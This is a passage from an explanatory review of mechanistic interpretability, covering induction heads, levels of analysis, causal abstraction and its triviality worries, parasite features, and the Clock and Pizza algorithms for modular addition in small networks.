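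Yin and Steinhardt also saw some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads, so copying might still be a necessary stage of training. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Yet on 34 tasks that call for an answer of the "Cairo" kind, it averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. These are low scores from small models, and the model still had some weak induction heads, but few-shot learning evidently does not need strong copying first.

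Kapl and colleagues reported less one-sided results in October 2026. They compared three models with about 3 billion parameters: an ordinary model, the one grown by duplicating layers, and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, few-shot learning depended more on function-vector heads, and improvement over the course of a text depended more on induction heads. But removing induction heads hurt few-shot learning more in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one. How much induction heads matter for few-shot learning therefore depends partly on how developers build the network.

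The two-head circuit is still a good explanation of copying, but it does not explain most of what larger models do with examples. Extending the explanation to that behavior changed both the scale of description, from two heads to a whole model, and the function to be explained.

### How many levels are there?

McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that Marr's scheme itself encourages people to confuse levels of analysis with scales of description. When we move from "the register adds" to the procedure for carrying digits, two things change. We break one operation into smaller ones, which is a change of grain. We also switch from talking about numbers to talking about the symbols that stand for them, which McClamrock treats as a change of context. We now describe things by their own properties instead of their role in something larger.

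The level of analysis and the scale of description can change separately. In a carburettor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a throttle tells us its role, but the part we are describing is still the same size.

The grain of description can also change many times. McClamrock gives the example of a Lisp program that fetches the first item on a list. Lisp doesn't specify how the computer does this. A machine-language program does the fetching, and logic gates carry out that program. Like a network's weights, the machine-language program can count as implementation when we study the Lisp program, or as algorithm when we study the gates. A system could therefore have many algorithmic levels, and McClamrock says researchers have to find out how many a brain has.

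The same is true of induction heads. Finding the matching label is one step in the circuit's algorithm, and that step has its own algorithm, which compares queries with keys. Vilas and colleagues list the work on induction heads among studies of primitives, so the whole circuit could also be one step in a larger algorithm.

McClamrock proposes asking three questions at each scale of description: what the structure is, what its parts contribute to the larger system, and how smaller components carry out the operations taken as basic at that scale. The same three questions can then be asked at any number of scales. This answers the objection and fits Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr's levels as perspectives.

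The "why" question does get a different kind of answer for small parts, though. The answer for a single head refers first to the rest of the network, rather than to the outside world as it does for a whole system. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that induction heads learned less from the context when researchers switched off a separate group of heads that track which context the model is in. Studying an induction head alone would miss this dependence. Some parts may contribute so little that the question has no interesting answer.

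McClamrock's reply does not make every grain equally useful. A coarse description has to stay close to what the system does. An adder that fails only on astronomically large numbers is still an adder for most purposes, but one that fails on everything above 7 is not. A fine description can obscure the important pattern with detail. Williams and colleagues add that the best way to divide up a network depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling its outputs or predicting how it will treat new inputs. They doubt that there is one true division.

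### What the confusion costs

Finding a circuit does not complete the algorithmic explanation, because a circuit is not itself an algorithm. Vilas and colleagues say that many interpretability studies stop after showing that a component affects a behaviour, without showing what the component does. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook distinguish two activities that such studies conflate. *Decomposition* breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, and *localisation* assigns each function to a part of the network. Without decomposition, researchers can only assign the whole behaviour to a part of the network.

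Suppose that removing an induction head stops a model from copying. This shows that the head matters, but not whether the circuit uses labels or positions. To tell these algorithms apart, we would have to look at the earlier head, which attends to the token just before the current one if the circuit uses labels, or to earlier copies of the current token if it uses positions.

The mistake can also spoil practical work. Vilas and colleagues cite research on a GPT model in which some middle layers carried factual information, but changing those layers did not reliably change the facts the model recalled. They suggest that researchers had misunderstood what the layers do because nobody had specified the steps by which the model recalls a fact.

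Even a part of a network that visibly performs the right operation may not matter much. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short strings of random tokens and their copies to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot learning did not reliably improve. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt models trained only on natural text the most, which suggests that much of the extra activity was redundant.

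The opposite mistake is to treat a description of the whole model as an account of purpose. "The model continues repeated passages" is the coarsest kind of description, but it doesn't explain why copying suits the task, which depends on the text. In the data that Şahin and colleagues used, a model could have predicted 31.7% of the tokens by finding an earlier matching pair and copying what came next.

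Their experiment also supports the idea that models learn to copy because copying reduces training error on tokens that can be copied. A quarter of the way through training, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy. Accuracy was only 13.3% for a second model, for which the researchers ignored errors on copyable tokens during training. It was 93.5% for a third model, for which they ignored errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

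## What does it take for a network to implement an algorithm?

When we say that two attention heads copy by matching labels, or that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two paths, we are claiming that a network implements an algorithm. On the simplest account, a system implements an algorithm if its states correspond to the algorithm's states and occur in the right order. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this account is far too loose, because if we can choose the correspondence freely, almost any object implements almost any program.

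Suppose a traffic light's program goes from green to amber to red, and a rock in the morning sun warms from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees. If we let 10 degrees stand for green, 11 for amber and 12 for red, the rock passes through the program's states in order. The same temperatures could also stand for three steps of a chess program. Philosophers call arguments like this *triviality arguments* because, if they succeed, the claim that a system implements an algorithm is true of everything and therefore uninformative.

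But a program also specifies what would happen in cases that don't occur. If a pedestrian had pressed the button, the light would have changed early, and our labels for the rock leave this case out. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it has a separate part for each part of the program's state, and these parts affect one another as the program requires. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard make this kind of reply precise using *causal abstraction*, a relation in which interventions on a simple model and matching interventions on a detailed system have matching effects.

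### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, with a rule that computes each variable from earlier ones. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities such as a carry digit. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule, usually by holding the variable at a chosen value, while later variables are still computed by their own rules.

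Call the detailed system *L* and the simple model *H*. We need one translation, τ, that turns the values of *L*'s variables into values of *H*'s variables, and another, ω, that turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The condition is

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we make the matching intervention on the algorithm and run that. The results must be the same.

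*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't specify where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by giving each of those variables its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for reading its value from that group. Some network variables may belong to no group.

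### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists sometimes test whether people and animals can tell if two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two circles followed by two stars should get a "yes", because the objects within each pair match. A circle and a square followed by a star and a moon should also get a "yes", because the objects within each pair differ. Two circles followed by a star and a moon should get a "no". People and chimpanzees can learn this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

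An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 otherwise, and *B*₂ is defined the same way for the other two. The output *C* is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network that implements this algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. We can let each input be 0 or 1. Writing ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the first hidden layer is

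*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the first two inputs are the same, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If they differ, exactly one of these neurons is 1. So the sum *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 0 when the first two inputs match and 1 when they differ. The sum *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄ is likewise 0 when the second pair of inputs match and 1 when they differ.

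The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output neuron multiplies these by the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. Since the first two terms add up to the difference between *p* and *q*, the output is

*y* = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | Sum before ReLU | Output *y* | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same relation |
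| Alike | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Relations differ |
| Different | Alike | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Relations differ |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Same relation |

An output of zero means *C* = 1, and anything above zero means *C* = 0. The last two weights have to be negative, because with +0.99, two different pairs would give an output of 1.98, and the network would get that case wrong. The weights also can't be exactly −1, because every output would then be zero.

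To match the network to the algorithm, we assign *h*₁ and *h*₂ to *B*₁, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ to *B*₂. Each variable is 1 if its two neurons have equal activations. We don't assign the second hidden layer to any variable.

We can now test the match with an *interchange intervention*, another name for activation patching. The input whose run we alter is the *base*, and the input that supplies the activations is the *source*. Let the base be (0, 0, 0, 0). Both pairs are alike, all the first-layer neurons are 0, and so is the output. Let the source be (0, 0, 1, 0), where the second pair is different and *h*₃ = 1. We run the network on the base but insert the source's values for *h*₃ and *h*₄. Now *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, the second hidden layer becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "relations differ". The corresponding intervention on the algorithm keeps *B*₁ = 1 from the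 base and inserts *B*₂ = 0 from the source. These are unequal, so *C* = 0, which also means that the relations differ.

There are 16 possible inputs, so 256 ways to choose a base and a source. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

The network and the algorithm don't agree on every possible intervention. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 0, 1), where *h*₄ = 1, and we copy only *h*₃ = 1 from the source. Both neurons are then 1, so our reading rule gives *B*₂ = 1 and the algorithm answers "same relation". But *q* is 2, so the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "relations differ". The match still holds, because no input makes both neurons active and the definition allows a reading rule to cover only activations that inputs can produce. But this disagreement shows that a claim of implementation always depends on which interventions we choose.

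### Why trained networks usually need a rotation

Someone designed this network to keep each variable in its own neurons, but gradient descent usually spreads several variables over the same neurons. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network on the same task and could not match each variable to a set of neurons that passed the test. The algorithm fit once they rotated the activation space.

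A two-neuron example shows why copying individual neurons can fail to change one variable alone. Suppose a network has variables *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and encodes them in neurons with activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Both variables are 0 for the base input and 1 for the source input, so the activations are (0, 0) for the base and (2, 0) for the source. We want to insert the source's value of *a* into the base and leave *b* unchanged. Copying the first neuron changes both variables, and copying the second changes nothing. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one axis depends only on *a* and the other only on *b*. Copying the source's position along the first axis and rotating back gives (1, 1), which means *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

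In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* looks for it by gradient descent. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for the swap, which for a single source comes to

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹(*K R b* + *T R s*)

where *b* and *s* are the activations on the base and the source, and *R* is the rotation. *K* keeps some of the rotated coordinates from the base, *T* takes the remaining ones from the source, and *R*⁻¹ rotates the result back. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The search adjusts *R* until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

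Researchers then calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the only answers are yes and no, guessing would score about 50%.

The rotation is an *alignment map*, a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Gradient descent trained this map to make the test succeed, so the result is informative only if the map could have failed.

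### Maps that fit any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that raises this worry. It does the pair-comparison task with two intermediate variables. *D*₁ records whether the first pair is alike, and *D*₂ is the final answer, calculated in one step from all four inputs. The output copies *D*₂. The circuit never compares the second pair separately.

Yet we can define a new variable that is 1 whenever *D*₁ equals *D*₂, which happens exactly when the second pair is alike. The circuit implements the original algorithm, with its two separate comparisons, when we describe it in terms of *D*₁ and this new variable. We can intervene to set the second pair to "different" by overwriting the final answer, but to intervene on the first pair, we have to replace the whole rule for *D*₂ as well as the value of *D*₁.

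Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible for nearly every network if we allow any alignment map at all. Any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as it is for texts, even if the list never ends.
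- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The map constructed in the proof rewrites the activations for each input as a list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the input. We can therefore read any variable in the algorithm from any one of these numbers. Swapping one number from a source into a base usually gives a combination that no input produces, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough of these, because activations vary continuously and the inputs form a list. The map therefore makes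 the network match the algorithm by using the algorithm's own answers.

Geiger and colleagues regard this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Mapping an algorithm onto the rock left open what would happen under different conditions, but here the map itself supplies the correct result in every case.

A map can be proven to exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on a small network that had learned the pair-comparison task. The *identity* map uses the neurons as they are, the *linear* map works like a rotation, and the *non-linear* map is itself a neural network that can run backwards as well as forwards. With linear maps, the algorithm with two comparisons fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network has finished using those variables by then. With non-linear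 maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached a fit of more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read short texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and break off just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

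A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers, doesn't cover them. The most likely explanation is that the map, trained on a million interventions, had learned the task itself. The language model then only had to retain the input and provide a way to produce each name.

Every map failed for one algorithm that also solves the pair-comparison task. Its only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, and the maps scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55%. They think the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes. So a failure can reflect the limits of the map instead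 of the algorithm the network uses.

The *non-linear representation dilemma* concerns which maps to allow between a network and an algorithm. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way, but if they allow any map, finding one that works is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. They have no accepted rule for how complex a map may be.

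The first risk is more serious if networks often encode variables non-linearly. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences do this. The direction of an activation pattern encodes which symbol is present, and its size encodes the symbol's position. For large language models, the evidence is disputed. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle in activation space, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear and Geiger and colleagues count as a multidimensional linear feature. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly.

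### Many explanations of one tiny network

Even without flexible maps, many explanations may pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

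They looked for explanations in two ways, one of which started with circuits. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining circuit that still computed exclusive or. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit with a logical operation, such as AND, that was consistent with its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 sets of labels each, or more than 45,000 explanations.

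The other approach was to start with an algorithm. They wrote XOR (exclusive or) as a formula with intermediate steps, then searched for groups of neurons that matched those steps under every interchange intervention. They tried only two formulas but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

An intervention could decide between some of the 45,000 explanations. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, the output neuron depends on two earlier neurons. Under one set of labels, the output is 1 whenever the first neuron is off. Under another, it is 1 only when the first is off and the second is on. The two sets disagree only when both neurons are off, which never happens on the four possible inputs. But we could turn both off by taking their values from different inputs, and the network's response would rule out at least one set of labels.

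Interventions reduce the number of candidates a good deal, but they can still leave more than one algorithm. The network containing that circuit had 114,230 explanations of the first kind. Of the 56 formulas for exclusive or that were tried on it, four passed the intervention test. One formula may also match several groups of neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that alignment maps between a given network and a given simple model are not unique.

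As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

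It is hard to know what this implies for language models. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four functions, probably because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more tasks but is also far larger, and nobody can list all its circuits.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. But Marr's algorithmic question is which steps a system actually uses. Two explanations that make the same predictions on every input tested so far can still differ on a new one, as counting and averaging did for the bracket circuit Gao and colleagues traced.

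### Are linear maps strict enough?

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The best evidence for this restriction comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. Sutter and colleagues used a task that two formulas solve equally well. For any conditions P, Q and R, "P and Q, or Q and R" is equivalent to "Q, and either P or R". They trained one network to hold the intermediate steps of the first formula in its second layer. In that layer, a linear map fitted the first formula perfectly and the second only about 75% of the time. In a network trained on the second formula, a linear map fitted that formula perfectly and the first only about 65% of the time. With non-linear maps, these differences almost disappeared.

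Linear maps can also fail, as any informative test must be able to. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry digit in two versions of a model that works through four-digit problems. After a swap that should have changed the carry, the models gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The models may still have a carry digit that the search missed, but the result shows that the method doesn't find every variable researchers look for.

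It can still find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The model is given one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

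The model might also have a direction that controls the verb, with a value of −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are". The gender and verb values are then −1 and −0.5 for a sentence about a man, and 1 and −0.5 for a sentence about a woman. We can choose a map with one axis for the sum of the two values and another for their difference, which is a 45-degree turn. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If we copy the woman's sum into the sentence about the man and keep the man's difference of −0.5, the values become 0 for gender and 0.5 for the verb, so the model writes "are". Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

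Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Using two sentences about women would expose this example, since the swap would change nothing and the model would still write "is". But that check would not catch a false algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. The researchers found parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

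Swapping a parasite feature changes the output, so it could still be useful for controlling a model. In a related dispute, Wu and others defended distributed alignment search by arguing that its explanations allow prediction and control. But a parasite feature is the wrong explanation of how the model normally chooses its output.

### Simplicity and new inputs

Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. If that means the simplest algorithm, the preference doesn't help against the theorem, because a very simple algorithm can be paired with an extremely complex map. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring simplicity would settle their cases, and ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival.

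The complexity of the map is more informative. For the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly both before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. So as the model learned the task, simpler maps came to fit it well. Researchers can measure how complex a map needs to be, but they have no cut-off for how complex it can be before the network no longer counts as implementing the algorithm. Researchers who debated how complex a probe should be faced the same trade-off earlier and never resolved it.

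Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, so in a minimal sense the network does implement all those algorithms. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. If a child who has compared pairs of shapes and faces really uses the algorithm with two comparisons, the child should also manage pairs of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. A map that only looks up answers for shapes and faces gives no basis for predicting how the child will do with arrows.

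Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. In their main experiment with language models, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training data. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, the non-linear map still fitted perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. This is the most encouraging result for causal abstraction in their paper, because changing the test names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, even with non-linear maps allowed. But it covers only one algorithm in one size of model. A parasite feature might also pass the test, since a direction that encodes gender for familiar nouns would probably encode it for new ones.

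A harder test is to predict what the model will do when nobody intervenes. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who used only linear maps to locate variables in models and then predicted how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars falls between two numbers might not be able to answer the same question in Turkish lira. Models tended to succeed when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used, and measuring those variables helped predict success where other methods could fail.

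An algorithm may fit some inputs and not others, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which ones it fits. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to identify them. Researchers link two inputs if swapping activations between them has the predicted effect in both directions, then look for groups in which nearly all the inputs are linked to one another. The algorithm explains the model's behaviour within such a group, and the remaining inputs need a different explanation.

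## When do two networks run the same algorithm?

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it by different steps. This is easier to check when we can write down the task's function completely and the networks are small enough to examine neuron by neuron. Researchers have often used addition modulo a number *p*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. They disagree about whether networks trained on this task learn two algorithms or one.

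### Adding on a circle

Hours on a clock face add in this way, with *p* = 12. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 11 plus 3 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. A network could memorise the answers for all 144 pairs of hours, so researchers usually train it on some of the pairs and test it on the rest.

Networks that learn the task often arrange the numbers in a circle. A network replaces each input with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it learns during training. In the right plane, the embedding of the number *a* is close to the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the circle's *frequency*, which sets the angle between consecutive numbers. With *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, each step is 30°, so 11 is at 330° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2.

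### The Clock and the Pizza

The network has coordinates to work with, not angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to get from the coordinates of *a* and *b* to their sum. One of these, the *Clock*, had already appeared in work by Nanda and others. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

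sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Together they give the point on the circle for *a* + *b*. To score a possible answer *c*, the network multiplies this point's coordinates by those of *c* and adds the products. By the same identities, the score is

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. For 11 and 3, the coordinates are (0.87, −0.5) and (0, 1), and the identities give (0.5, 0.87), the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87 each.

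The *Pizza* starts by averaging the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

For 11 and 3, the midpoint is (0.43, 0.25), at an angle of 30°, half of the 60° we want. For 8 and 6, which also add up to 2, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the midpoints fall in two opposite slices of the pizza. Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, because twice 30° is 60°, and twice 210° is 420°, which is the same angle as 60°.

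Absolute values are enough to double an angle, at least roughly. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is within about 0.17 of cos 2*t*, and turning the axes by 45° gives a similar formula for sin 2*t*. If the midpoint is (*m*, *n*), the network can compute

|*m*| − |*n*| and (|*m* + *n*| − |*m* − *n*|)/√2

For 11 and 3, these come to 0.18 and 0.35, a point at about 63°, and the nearest number is still 2. Scoring each *c* as before gives approximately

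|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock multiplies a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. An ordinary neuron can't do this directly, because it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, not by one another. An attention layer can, because it multiplies the content of each token by an amount that depends on the tokens. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

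The Pizza's weakness is its extra factor, which is 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 9 and 3 add up to 0, but the midpoint of both pairs is the centre, and every answer gets the same score there. When *p* is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close.

Networks avoid this problem by adding up the scores from several circles with different frequencies. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. Using several circles also helps separate the right answer from wrong ones. Suppose *p* = 59 and a network uses the Clock formula with *k* = 17. An answer 7 too high scores 0.99, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one step more than two full turns of 59 steps. But the same answer scores −0.62 on a circle with *k* = 3 and 0.19 on one with *k* = 44.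 Its total over the three circles is 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight every token equally, so the network could not use it to multiply. Both networks learned circles and got every answer right, but they differed on two measures.

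The first measure compares how a score responds to a small change in the embedding of *a* and to the same change in the embedding of *b*. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*. The average similarity between the responses was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

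The other measure divides how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same gap *a* − *b* by how much it varies overall. The Pizza's extra factor depends on the gap, so this ratio should be low for the Pizza. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues also left only one circle at a time in the embeddings. The network with fixed attention then fell to zero accuracy for certain gaps, as the Pizza predicts, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the gap. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

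When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Some intermediate networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for being circular. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks add.

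### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

The neurons in trained networks achieve the same effect as the two formulas with absolute values, but in a more complicated way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that Zhong and colleagues had established this effect by brute force, running the layer on every input and checking that the angle doubled. This check shows what the layer computes but not how it does so.

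Yip and colleagues studied a network with fixed attention and 512 neurons. They found that a neuron that responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. A neuron that prefers midpoints at 20°, for example, favours answers near 40°. The preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

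∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where φ runs from −π to π. The input to each neuron contains half the angle, and the result contains the whole angle.

The actual network differed from this integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the circle. Yip and colleagues could prove from the weights alone, without running the network on all the inputs, that the error was at most 48% to 70%. This guarantee is loose, but they could not have given one with so little computation without knowing something about how the layer works. The gap between 5% and 70% shows how much they had yet to explain about why the rectangles fit so well. The same pattern appeared in most of the 150 additional networks they trained.

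"Double the angle" is one step in the Pizza algorithm, and that step has its own algorithm, numerical integration. McClamrock's point about grain applies here because Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza correctly but left out a layer of detail.

A network can use the Pizza and still have scores that look like the Clock's. The network Yip and colleagues studied could not use attention to multiply, yet the Clock formula fitted its scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit). They traced the difference to a weaker signal in most neurons at twice their main frequency. This signal helps the right answer most when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the circles with doubled frequencies but thought they had little effect on the final answer. Their test removed all but one circle, which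 also removed this correction, so the Pizza formula fitted well.

### One scheme based on remainders

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They take inspiration from the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which breaks a problem about a large number into problems about its factors. For instance, to add 11 and 9 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5. Modulo 3, the sum is 2 + 0 = 2. Modulo 5, it is 1 + 4 = 5, which leaves 0. The answer is 5, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5.

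Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a *coset*, and the answer is the one number that all the sets share. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so it can't be split up in this way. But a circle can still narrow down the answer, because a neuron can respond to a range of neighbouring positions on it. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers at those positions an *approximate coset*. On a circle with a different frequency, the same numbers are in a different order, so a neuron there picks out a different set. After a few circles, only the right answer is in all the sets, or at least has the highest total.

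They also worked out how many circles this takes. Suppose a network uses *m* randomly chosen frequencies, so that the right answer scores *m*. With probability at least ρ, it will beat every wrong answer by more than δ*m* if

*m* > (2 ln *p* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *p* = 59, five frequencies are enough to give the right answer a 90% chance of leading by at least a tenth of its own score. For *p* = 5,900, nine are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of *p*, as it does in the exact remainder method.

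McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with both kinds of attention and networks with no attention, using one to four layers and many values of *p*. In nearly every first layer, a neuron's input was close to the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b* with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with these idealised waves usually left the networks' accuracy unchanged. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *p*. When *p* was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

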